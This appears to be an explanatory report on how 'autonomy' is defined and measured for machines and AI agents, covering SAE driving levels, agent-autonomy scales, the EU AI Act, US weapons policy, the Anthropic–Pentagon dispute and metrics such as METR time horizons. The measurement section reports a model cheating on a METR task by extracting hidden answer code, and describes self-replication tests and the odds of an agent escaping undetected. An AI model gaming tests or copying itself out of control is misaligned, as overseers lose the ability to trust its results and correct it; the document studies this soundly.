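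The sentence is less clear about oversight. A patrol out of radio contact, or a drone whose signal the enemy has jammed, may go for hours without anyone being able to see or stop it. The Board maintains that people supervise every autonomous system at some level, citing the limits that designers build into the software. This idea of supervision resembles Mindell's wrapper in its broad sense, which includes designers who can no longer step in.

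### What a driving level combines

The car industry adopted a new ladder anyway. SAE, a society of automotive engineers, first published its standard J3016 in 2014. It has six levels:

- 0: a person does all the driving;
- 1: the car helps with either steering or speed;
- 2: the car controls both, while the person watches the road;
- 3: the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but the person must take over when asked;
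- 4: the car also deals with its own failures in those conditions, for instance by pulling over;
- 5: the car does all this wherever a person could reasonably drive.

Each step from level 2 to level 5 changes something different. At level 3, the person may stop watching the road. At level 4, the person no longer has to be ready to take over, but also has less power to intervene. A level 3 car hands back control as soon as its driver asks for it, while a level 4 car may delay, which could be sensible in the middle of a bend. Level 5 changes only the range of conditions. In the notation used earlier, the task T grows, and the car's reliable actions C have to grow with it.

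A driving level records the role that the manufacturer designed the car to play, not how well the car performs it. A slow campus shuttle that often gets stuck can be at level 4, while an excellent motorway assistant stays at level 2 if its driver has to keep watching. The level also doesn't establish where a car may legally drive, because the committee that wrote the standard describes its categories as technical, not legal.

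The committee avoids the word "autonomous". It explains that robotics researchers had long used the word for systems with the "ability and authority" to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, a phrase that combines two meanings of full autonomy, capability and authority. People then began to use "autonomous" loosely for anything automated, which obscured whether a car depends on outside help, such as data from other vehicles. The committee would call a car that depends on such help cooperative. It adds that in law autonomy means self-government, whereas even the most advanced automated car obeys its user. The committee therefore calls Level 5 "full driving automation", although many people who use its scale talk about levels of autonomy.

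### From cars to AI agents

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), one of the borrowers, defines an AI agent's autonomy as its capacity to act without external direction or control, and grades it from A.0 to A.5. An agent at A.1 can do one automated task. At A.2 it can do several, while its principal, the person it acts for, stays ready to take control. At A.3 it does most tasks but needs the principal's input on critical decisions. At A.4 it does every task in certain circumstances, and the principal steps in when circumstances differ. At A.5, the "full autonomy" quoted earlier from *Defining AI Agents*, it performs all tasks without oversight or control.

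At SAE's top level, level 5, the car doesn't need a driver, while at A.5 the agent also has no one overseeing it. A system that could do every task in all circumstances but worked under supervision would therefore fit neither A.4, which describes a less capable system, nor A.5, which rules out supervision.

The shift affects Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's advice. They conclude that because full autonomy entails the principal losing control, it isn't a desirable goal unless people contain the system's effects, limit its capabilities and align it robustly. The loss of control follows from how they define A.5, not from an agent's ability to do all its tasks.

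They also recommend stronger oversight for more autonomous agents, with continuous monitoring and a way to override those at A.4. This advice is sensible but circular if a lack of oversight is part of what makes an agent autonomous. If a company installed excellent monitoring around an agent at A.5, the agent would drop to a lower level, where the same advice would call for less monitoring. The company can avoid this circularity by basing the level of monitoring on what the agent can do and how much harm it could cause.

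Autonomy is only one of their four scales. The others rate an agent's effect on its surroundings, the complexity of its goals and the range of subjects it can handle, which helps to distinguish systems with the same autonomy level. For example, AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools such as a web browser, are both rated A.3 for autonomy. AlphaGo needs people to start and end its games, and can affect nothing except a game of Go. Claude can carry out long sequences of actions on a computer, so it gets higher ratings on the other three scales.

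*Defining AI Agents* compares this ladder with one by Morris and colleagues, which grades the AI's role from tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues suggest that AI reaches the higher levels as its capabilities grow.

### Grading the user

Feng and colleagues base their scale on the user's role because they regard autonomy as something developers can choose. The user can be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They illustrate these five roles with an agent that has to report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

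When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and summarises articles on request, but the user plans the work. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and can pause it, but may be unable to take over. The agent contacts an approver only when it can't continue alone, for example because it needs a password or consent for a consequential step. An observer can read a log of the agent's actions and press an emergency off-switch.

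On Feng and colleagues' ladder, the user loses the power to take over before losing the power to approve. An observer keeps some ability to see and stop the agent, so a "fully autonomous" agent can still be under oversight, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of full autonomy rules that out. Feng and colleagues' off-switch provides real oversight only if somebody is reading the log and can react before the damage is done.

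They recognise that approval can also be nearly useless. Users who lose interest may approve whatever they see, and an agent that needs one easy click before doing something dangerous may be about as risky as one that needs none. Both points are reasons not to treat the levels as a scale of danger. They also allow for a weak agent at a high level, such as one that runs unsupervised all day but whose only tool is a calculator.

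The proposed test makes an agent's level depend on its capability again, because the level is set by the least help the agent needs to pass. An evaluator gives the agent some tasks and sets a pass mark. If the agent reaches the mark with no help, it is at level 5. If it fails, the evaluator repeats the test with a user who grants or refuses approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes.

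An agent may fail the first round because it isn't good enough, which is a limit on capability, or because its developers made it wait for approval, which is a limit on authority. Either way, it gets the same lower level. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy and capability need separate measurements, but the level alone can't show which limit caused the failure, though the records of what the user did could.

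### Two scales for capability and permission

Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil object that autonomy scales modelled on SAE's combine what a system can do with what people allow it to do. They rate the two on separate scales and give each level of permission an informal name.

| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Permission (A): what it may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and give a result when called | One limited task each time a person calls it ("hands on") |
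| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, which people carry out ("instructions on") |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that people define | Carry out several steps under supervision ("eyes on") |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work when given a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody supervising each step ("mind on") |
| 5 | Run an entire operation, monitoring itself and adapting | Make decisions under policies that people set beforehand ("mind off") |

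Reviewers rate a system's capability first. A system rated C4 can have no permission higher than A4. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, considering how much harm the system could do, whether people could reverse that harm, who would be accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level of permission. A system that is too risky even at A1 has to go back to its designers.

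Their example is the drilling-data agent described earlier, which they rate at C4 and deploy at A3. It has a coordinating program and four specialised agents, each of which would be C3 alone. When somebody asks it to "find and fix data gaps", one agent looks for the gaps, another searches the logs for their cause, and a third starts a repair. The whole system is rated C4 because it breaks a goal into parts and combines the results. Engineers limit each agent's reasoning to three or four steps because language models become less reliable over longer chains.

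Supervision is practical here because people can check the results against independent records and undo the repairs. The company could also choose A2, where the system recommends repairs and people make them. It could move from A2 to A3 as it gained confidence, and back if conditions changed, without having to reassess what the system can do.

A second system helps engineers at oil and gas wells, who have about 20,000 written field reports to review each year. It is at C3 but may only give advice, because people can't easily check its conclusions and can't undo a bad choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. In both examples permission is one level below capability, though Zheng and colleagues say this isn't a rule.

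The capability scale also has a gap. A market forecast counts as C1 if it comes from a statistical model alone, and as C2 if the system also reasons about market sentiment and internal business knowledge. These levels don't depend on whether the forecasts are right. A C2 system that forecasts poorly would therefore outrank a C1 system that forecasts well, and would be eligible for more permission. The mistake may be caught later, when risk is considered, but the cap that capability is supposed to set would already be too high.

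### One coding agent, several verdicts

In another invented example, a company uses an agent to repair faults in an online shop. The task has four steps: find the fault, write a repair, test it and install it on the live site. The agent correctly repaired 95 of 100 old faults, which the company accepts as reliable. It announces each repair in a chat channel ten minutes before installing it. If the shop stops working afterwards, the agent restores the previous version.

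On Friday the software has to wait for a programmer to approve each installation. On Saturday the company lets it install repairs without approval, while an engineer on duty reads the channel and can halt it with a switch. On Sunday the settings are the same, but the engineer is ill and nobody reads the channel until Monday. The software is the same on all three days. SAE's levels apply only to road vehicles, so their row is an analogy.

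| Scale | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, choice of action only, 1 to 10 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| SAE, by analogy, 0 to 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mitchell and colleagues, five levels | Top | Top | Top |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, A.0 to A.5 | A.3 | A.4 | No level fits |
| Feng and colleagues, 1 to 5 | 4 (approver) | 5 (observer) | 5 (observer) |
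| Zheng and colleagues, capability, C1 to C5 | C4 | C4 | C4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission, A1 to A5 | A3 | A3 | A3 on paper, A4 in practice |
| Can it do the whole task unaided? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May it do so unasked? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it beyond oversight? | No | No | Yes |

On Friday the agent is halfway up the 1978 scale. It is also "fully autonomous" according to Mitchell and colleagues, because it writes and runs new code. Two people could give the agent these different ratings while agreeing about everything it does.

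The change from Saturday to Sunday may matter most to the shop's customers, because nobody is now watching to stop a bad repair. Sheridan and Verplank's level stays at 6 because the agent still announces each repair in time for somebody to stop it. Feng and colleagues' level stays at 5 because they grade how much involvement the developers designed the agent to need. That is reasonable for their purpose, since a developer can't know whether a customer's engineer is watching. They propose that an outside body issue certificates based on their levels, but such a certificate wouldn't show whether anyone was watching a particular agent.

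The engineer's absence matters on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, but no level fits this case. It isn't A.4, because that level requires somebody in reserve for unusual circumstances and the agent has nobody. It isn't A.5 either, because that level requires the agent to do all tasks and this one only repairs a shop.

Suppose an update makes the agent worse, so that it repairs 60 of every 100 old faults instead of 95. It still plans, writes and installs in the same way, and every rating on the published scales can stay the same. Feng and colleagues' test might detect the decline, because it has a pass mark. By the company's standard, the agent could no longer do the whole task reliably, so the answer to the first of the three questions would change to no.

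### Permission with the supervisor included

The table also shows a problem that remains after Zheng and colleagues separate capability from permission. The names of their permission levels, from "hands on" to "mind off", describe what people are doing. At A3, an agent's actions must have human approval, be reversible or come with some other way to limit the harm. An agent that asks before each step can therefore share a level with one that never asks but whose actions people can undo. The coding agent is at A3 on both Friday and Saturday, although it has more authority on Saturday.

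Between A3 and A4, people stop supervising individual steps, and the agent is also allowed to take consequential or irreversible actions without approval. Moving up one level changes both oversight and authority. An agent could have all the authority of A4 while an engineer watched every step and could halt it, but the framework has no separate way to record that oversight.

Companies have a good reason to link authority and oversight, because they may be willing to let an agent act only if somebody watches it. With a single level, a busy manager can see what the company has agreed to, and Zheng and colleagues wanted a system that engineers, lawyers and risk managers could all use.

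But permission stays in force until somebody decides to change it, while supervision can lapse without any decision. On Sunday the company's records still listed the coding agent as A3, "eyes on". To discover the lapse, somebody would have had to check who was on duty, how quickly they could step in and which repairs they could still undo.

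## What do laws and military rules mean by autonomy?

A legal or military definition of autonomy can determine which duties a manufacturer has or whose approval a weapon needs. The main laws and military rules combine capability, authority and oversight differently, so a machine may be autonomous under one but not another.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. *Article 3* defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but it doesn't list the levels. *Recital 12*, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the Act, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and of "capabilities to operate without human intervention".

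The words about capabilities refer to what a system can do. "Independence from human involvement" is harder to classify, because people can be involved by approving an action beforehand or watching and correcting it. More independence could therefore mean more authority or less oversight.

Suppose a program reads chest X-rays as well as a radiologist, but a radiologist checks every result before anyone acts on it. The program has a lot of autonomy if autonomy means capability, but very little if it means independence. It still counts as an AI system under the Act, because the definition requires only some autonomy and the program interprets each X-ray without human help.

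The ambiguity matters more in Article 14, which requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. If autonomy means capability, the X-ray program needs strong oversight because it can do so much alone. If autonomy means independence from people, the radiologist's checks lower the program's autonomy and so weaken the case for requiring those checks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's advice on AI agents is circular in the same way. A regulator could avoid this problem by reading autonomy as capability or by giving more weight to risk. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

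Article 14 describes oversight more clearly. The people in charge must be able to monitor the system, understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. The article also limits the authority to act on a system's output. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, nobody may normally act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

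A stop button is useless if nobody is there to press it, as happened with the coding agent on the Sunday its engineer was ill. Article 26 addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act still covers a capable system that is closely supervised, since the Act itself requires supervision.

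### A standard that almost nothing meets

Far fewer systems count as autonomous under the international standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), a vocabulary for AI. It requires an autonomous system to be "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without "external intervention, control or oversight". This definition combines the origin of goals, the possible fourth meaning of full autonomy, with the absence of oversight.

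The standard uses the term "full automation" for a machine that does a whole job alone, and places autonomy one level above it. A driverless taxi that never needed help would still not be autonomous, because a company decides where it drives and what it is for. The standard classes systems that work under outside control or oversight as "heteronomous", which includes nearly every machine in use.

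Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program that rewrote its own rules overnight, may be one of the few exceptions. Whether it qualifies depends on how one reads "capable". A program that could rewrite its goals unsupervised is still autonomous while its programmer watches if the definition describes an ability, but not if it describes the program's actual situation.

Under such a strict definition, companies can't advertise a vacuum cleaner as autonomous. But a company could also truthfully call its highly capable, completely unsupervised trading program "not autonomous" under the standard, because the program can't change its goals. A customer might wrongly take this to mean that somebody was watching the program.

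### Three kinds of weapon

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

The Pentagon's 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator can override but which need no further input after activation (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch's *Review 2023 US Policy Autonomy Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the 2023 text dropped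 the word "human" before "operator". An operator is still a person, though, so approval from a second computer would not make a weapon semi-autonomous.

A supervised weapon counts as autonomous because the definition depends on whether the machine selects the target. For example, a ship's gun might detect incoming missiles, choose which to shoot at and fire, while a sailor watches with a hand on the stop switch. The sailor provides oversight, but the gun has the authority to fire without human approval, which would put it at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder.

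The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, equates the directive's definition with "full autonomy" and contrasts this with supervised weapons. A member who read only the primer could conclude that the ship's gun isn't an autonomous weapon, although the directive expressly includes supervised weapons. Supervision does affect Pentagon approval, since most autonomous weapons need a special review by senior officials, but the directive exempts supervised ones that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

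The word "can" in the definition is also ambiguous, because it could refer to ability or permission. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* takes it to mean both, citing the Altius, a drone made by the defence company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to strike. The article concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly operated as a semi-autonomous one. If software enforces the requirement for an operator's decision, the drone is unable to strike alone until somebody changes the software, whereas if only orders enforce it, a commander could change the drone's category by changing the orders.

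People may also disagree about which category applied in a particular attack. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones that attacked retreating forces in Libya, apparently without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded the drones were fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says an operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes.

### The landmine and the missile

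The directive's categories reveal little about how much oversight a weapon has. A landmine, for example, has very little capability, since its pressure switch can't distinguish a soldier from a child. Once somebody has armed it, it has complete authority to explode, and nobody can monitor or stop it. It therefore seems to fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, although one might doubt that a pressure switch "selects" anything. The directive excludes mines, so it leaves this question unresolved.

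A "fire-and-forget" missile can follow a tank that a gunner has chosen, but it can't judge whether the tank is still worth hitting. The Congressional Research Service classes such missiles as semi-autonomous because a person identifies the target. After launch, the missile needs no further permission. If it has no link back to the gunner, nobody can call it off, even if the tank's crew climbs out to surrender. The missile is then beyond oversight for its whole flight, unlike the ship's gun, which is classed as autonomous.

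| Weapon | Category under the directive | What it can do alone | Must it ask before striking? | Can people stop it after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | None, since the directive excludes mines | Explode under pressure | No | No |
| Fire-and-forget missile with no data link | Semi-autonomous | Follow a target that a person chose | No | No |
| Altius, as Anduril described its use | Semi-autonomous | Carry out a whole mission | Yes | Yes, by refusing the strike |
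| Ship's gun with a sailor watching | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Find, choose and shoot down missiles | No | Yes, if the sailor reacts in time |
| V2U, a Russian drone, as Ukrainian intelligence described it | Autonomous | Find, choose and attack targets | No | Reportedly not |

There is still a good reason to treat the missile differently from the V2U. The gunner has seen the tank and decided to destroy it, and if the flight lasts only seconds, little is likely to change before the missile arrives. That reason weakens as the flight gets longer. Just Security describes a commander who launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks, or whether that would mean selecting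 new targets, which only an autonomous weapon may do.

Software that proposes targets raises a similar problem earlier in the process. Suppose a program lists 80 buildings and an officer approves the whole list in two minutes. A person has selected the targets, so the missiles that hit them may qualify as semi-autonomous. The officer has the authority to reject any building but can't check all 80 in two minutes.

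### What the directive requires

The directive requires all these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this doesn't require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each strike. Officials often describe the rule that way. A commander can exercise the required judgement before launch, by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon. The American government has explained that the "appropriate" level varies with the weapon and the situation, so the phrase doesn't guarantee any particular amount of oversight after launch.

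The directive's requirements separate the meanings of autonomy more clearly than its definitions do. A 2023 summary by the Department of Defense lists human judgement separately from demonstrated performance and reliability. To establish capability, the department must test weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who try to defeat them. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intends, or else stop or request input from the operator. If machine learning changes how the weapon works, the department must test it again. For oversight, the weapon's controls and displays must be easy for trained operators to understand.

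### Was the directive revised in 2026?

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the defence department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have changed its policy privately, since officials revised another important document that April without announcing it.

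Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), doesn't define autonomy, but it defines three other terms that come close to the meanings used here:

- reliability is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, which is close to capability;
- controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is oversight;
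- the chain of command is the succession of people who exercise authority to achieve a lawful objective.

The chain of command concerns authority among people, so the memorandum still has no term for the decisions a machine is allowed to make without being asked. The department could add one to the directive and then use these terms to state separately what a weapon can do, what it is allowed to do and who can stop it.

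The military changed its doctrine for choosing targets in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the doctrine describes a move from systems where "a human initiates actions" to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would give machines more authority but keep some oversight. The doctrine also suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts could be accurate, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine is about the future.

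Elsewhere the Pentagon uses "autonomous" more loosely. In September 2026 it announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that gives the command's mission as building and sustaining "unmanned capabilities". A drone that a pilot steers throughout its flight is unmanned but isn't autonomous under the directive.

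### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, these definitions became part of a public dispute between the defence department, which had begun to call itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered new contract terms for AI suppliers, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the department would deal only with companies that agreed to "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It said the department's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on preventing either, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

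Amodei refused the terms on 26 February. The next day, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". This definition combines authority with an apparent absence of oversight, and is narrower than the directive's. The ship's gun selects its own targets, so the Pentagon would call it autonomous, but the sailor at the stop switch arguably keeps it outside Amodei's definition. If a contract banned "fully autonomous weapons" without defining the term, the two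 sides could disagree about whether the ban covered that gun.

Amodei's main objection is that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He writes that the department declined an offer to work together on improving them. This is a claim about capability, so better models could make it obsolete, and Amodei accepts that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be critical to national defence. His warning deserves some weight because Anthropic knows its own product well and was risking a contract. But he gives no error rate and doesn't say which tasks or conditions he has in mind. These matter because shooting down missiles over open sea is a very different test from identifying fighters in a crowded town.

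The department could have accepted that Claude was too unreliable and still insisted on its terms, because a right to any lawful use would let it judge for itself when a model is good enough. That part of the dispute is about who decides what the machine may do. Amodei concedes that the department makes military decisions and may choose its contractors, but he claims the right to refuse to supply a product for a particular use, however well the product performs.

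"Lawful" also covers a lot here. According to the Congressional Research Service, American policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. So the Pentagon official's assurance to Bloomberg wouldn't have addressed Anthropic's concern, because a contract has to cover what the department may do later as well as what it does now.

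Amodei also objects that "without proper oversight", fully autonomous weapons can't be relied on to show the judgement that trained soldiers do, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. This fits awkwardly with his definition, because nobody can supervise a weapon in action if it takes people out of the loop entirely. He may mean oversight through testing beforehand and limits on where the weapon operates, or through an emergency stop. Only the emergency stop would let people intervene during an attack, and a weapon with one would arguably no longer be fully autonomous in his sense.

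The White House agrees that military AI should be controllable, but it wants the government alone to control it. Its June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier's off-switch would give another way to stop a dangerous system, but it would also let a company interrupt a military operation. Amodei doesn't ask for such a switch in his statement, and he says Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation.

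If the government alone is to supervise these systems, it matters whether it actually does. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is tiny and some of the projects were at an early stage, but the Pentagon's guidelines had encouraged such monitoring since 2021.

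Congress could settle part of the dispute by writing limits on autonomous weapons into law, which would also narrow what "any lawful use" allows. A Senate committee approved detailed rules in 2026, while the House version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its directive. By mid-November Congress had enacted neither, and according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), both bills expire if lawmakers don't agree on a final version by 3 January 2027.

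## What do current measurements of AI autonomy measure?

Regulators need to measure autonomy to write rules for autonomous machines, and companies need to measure it to decide how much freedom to give them. Several organisations now publish figures for AI agents. Some test what agents can do, some count how often people approve or interrupt the agents' work, and some estimate how much of a company's research agents carry out. These figures measure different things, so one can rise while another falls.

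### METR's time horizon

The best-known figure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, not the time the model takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays experts in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can take the form

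P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b shows how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

The choice of 50% makes a big difference to the horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two values make b about 0.585, and the same curve then puts the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, though the curve is unreliable so far from the middle. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one. A 50% horizon would have been of little use to the company with the invoice program, which wanted 999 correct actions in 1,000.

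An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company might therefore be able to rely on such an agent for some long jobs, if it could identify them.

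Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. After enlarging its collection to 228 tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, so few tasks remain that the best models fail.

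Cheating caused a different problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts raises the estimate to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raises it to more than 270. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

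A model that cheats on a test does something it can do but isn't allowed to do, so even a test of capability needs a rule about what is allowed. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is sensible because finding the answer that way doesn't show that the model can do the work.

Otherwise, the time horizon measures only capability. METR says it is not the length of time that agents can act autonomously, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their scores don't depend on whether anyone would give them such tasks outside the laboratory or whether a researcher watches them work.

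### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI agents could copy themselves to other computers. Its RepliBench tests, published in 2025, measure the component skills separately in a controlled setting: obtaining money and computing power, copying the numbers that make up a trained model, starting the copy on another machine, and keeping it running.

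The best model in the original tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. It struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Agents have since become much more capable, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

A success rate of one in ten would be too low for paying invoices, but it may be enough for an escape, since an agent that can keep trying has to succeed only once. However, an escape requires all the skills in sequence. An agent with an independent one-in-two chance at each of four stages would complete the sequence once in 16 attempts on average. Real computers may also have defences that the tests leave out, and somebody may notice the first failure. The tests therefore measure parts of a capability, but not whether an agent would try to escape or whether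 people would catch it.

### How people use Claude

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed records of ordinary use from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, a programming agent whose sessions the company can follow from start to finish. Others were nearly a million separate actions by agents that customers had built on Claude. To protect privacy, Claude classified the records, and the researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data.

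Anthropic's study uses "autonomy" informally to mean how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. This definition combines authority with the absence of oversight, but the study's separate figures are easier to interpret.

The researchers timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude started working until it finished or asked a question, or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October and January, the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat.

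A long turn could reflect a hard task, a slow model or a trusting user. A more capable model might have shorter turns because it does the same work faster. Anthropic points out that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, and infers that capability wasn't the only cause. That is reasonable, but it doesn't distinguish trust from inattention, since a turn lasts just as long whether or not the user is watching.

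Automatic approval is a better measure of authority, because it records a permission that somebody gave. Claude Code asks before each action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Anthropic suggests that users gradually came to trust the agent. But the analysis covered only people who signed up after 19 September, and the study appeared on 18 February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust Claude from the start.

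Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were still monitoring the agent, although they approved less of its work beforehand. Interruptions are evidence of some oversight, since people can't interrupt something they haven't noticed. However, Claude's classification of the reasons suggests that not all of them were about mistakes:

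- 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections;
- 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much;
- 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The other 91% of turns are harder to interpret because the study doesn't show whether nothing needed correcting or nobody was paying attention. To measure inattention, Anthropic would need to know how many errors users could have stopped but didn't.

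Claude also stops to ask questions, more often on complex tasks. Getting approval or confirmation before acting made up 11% of its reasons for stopping. These questions give people a chance to intervene, provided Claude asks when it should.

In the sample of customers' agents, 73% of actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes reported a person where there was none. But customers may have reviewed work later, which the estimates would miss.

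Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It compares the 42 minutes of a very long turn with Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours, which is how long a task would take a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, but still says that together they suggest people give models less latitude than they can handle. The figures don't show this, because an agent that does five hours of human work in 42 minutes may already be working at the limit of its ability.

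Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code is better evidence that the agent needs less help. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as the developers' choice, but Anthropic's study suggests that users and the model also help determine it.

### Companies that measure their own research

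In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures on how much AI contributes to building AI. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale's upper levels. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

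Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

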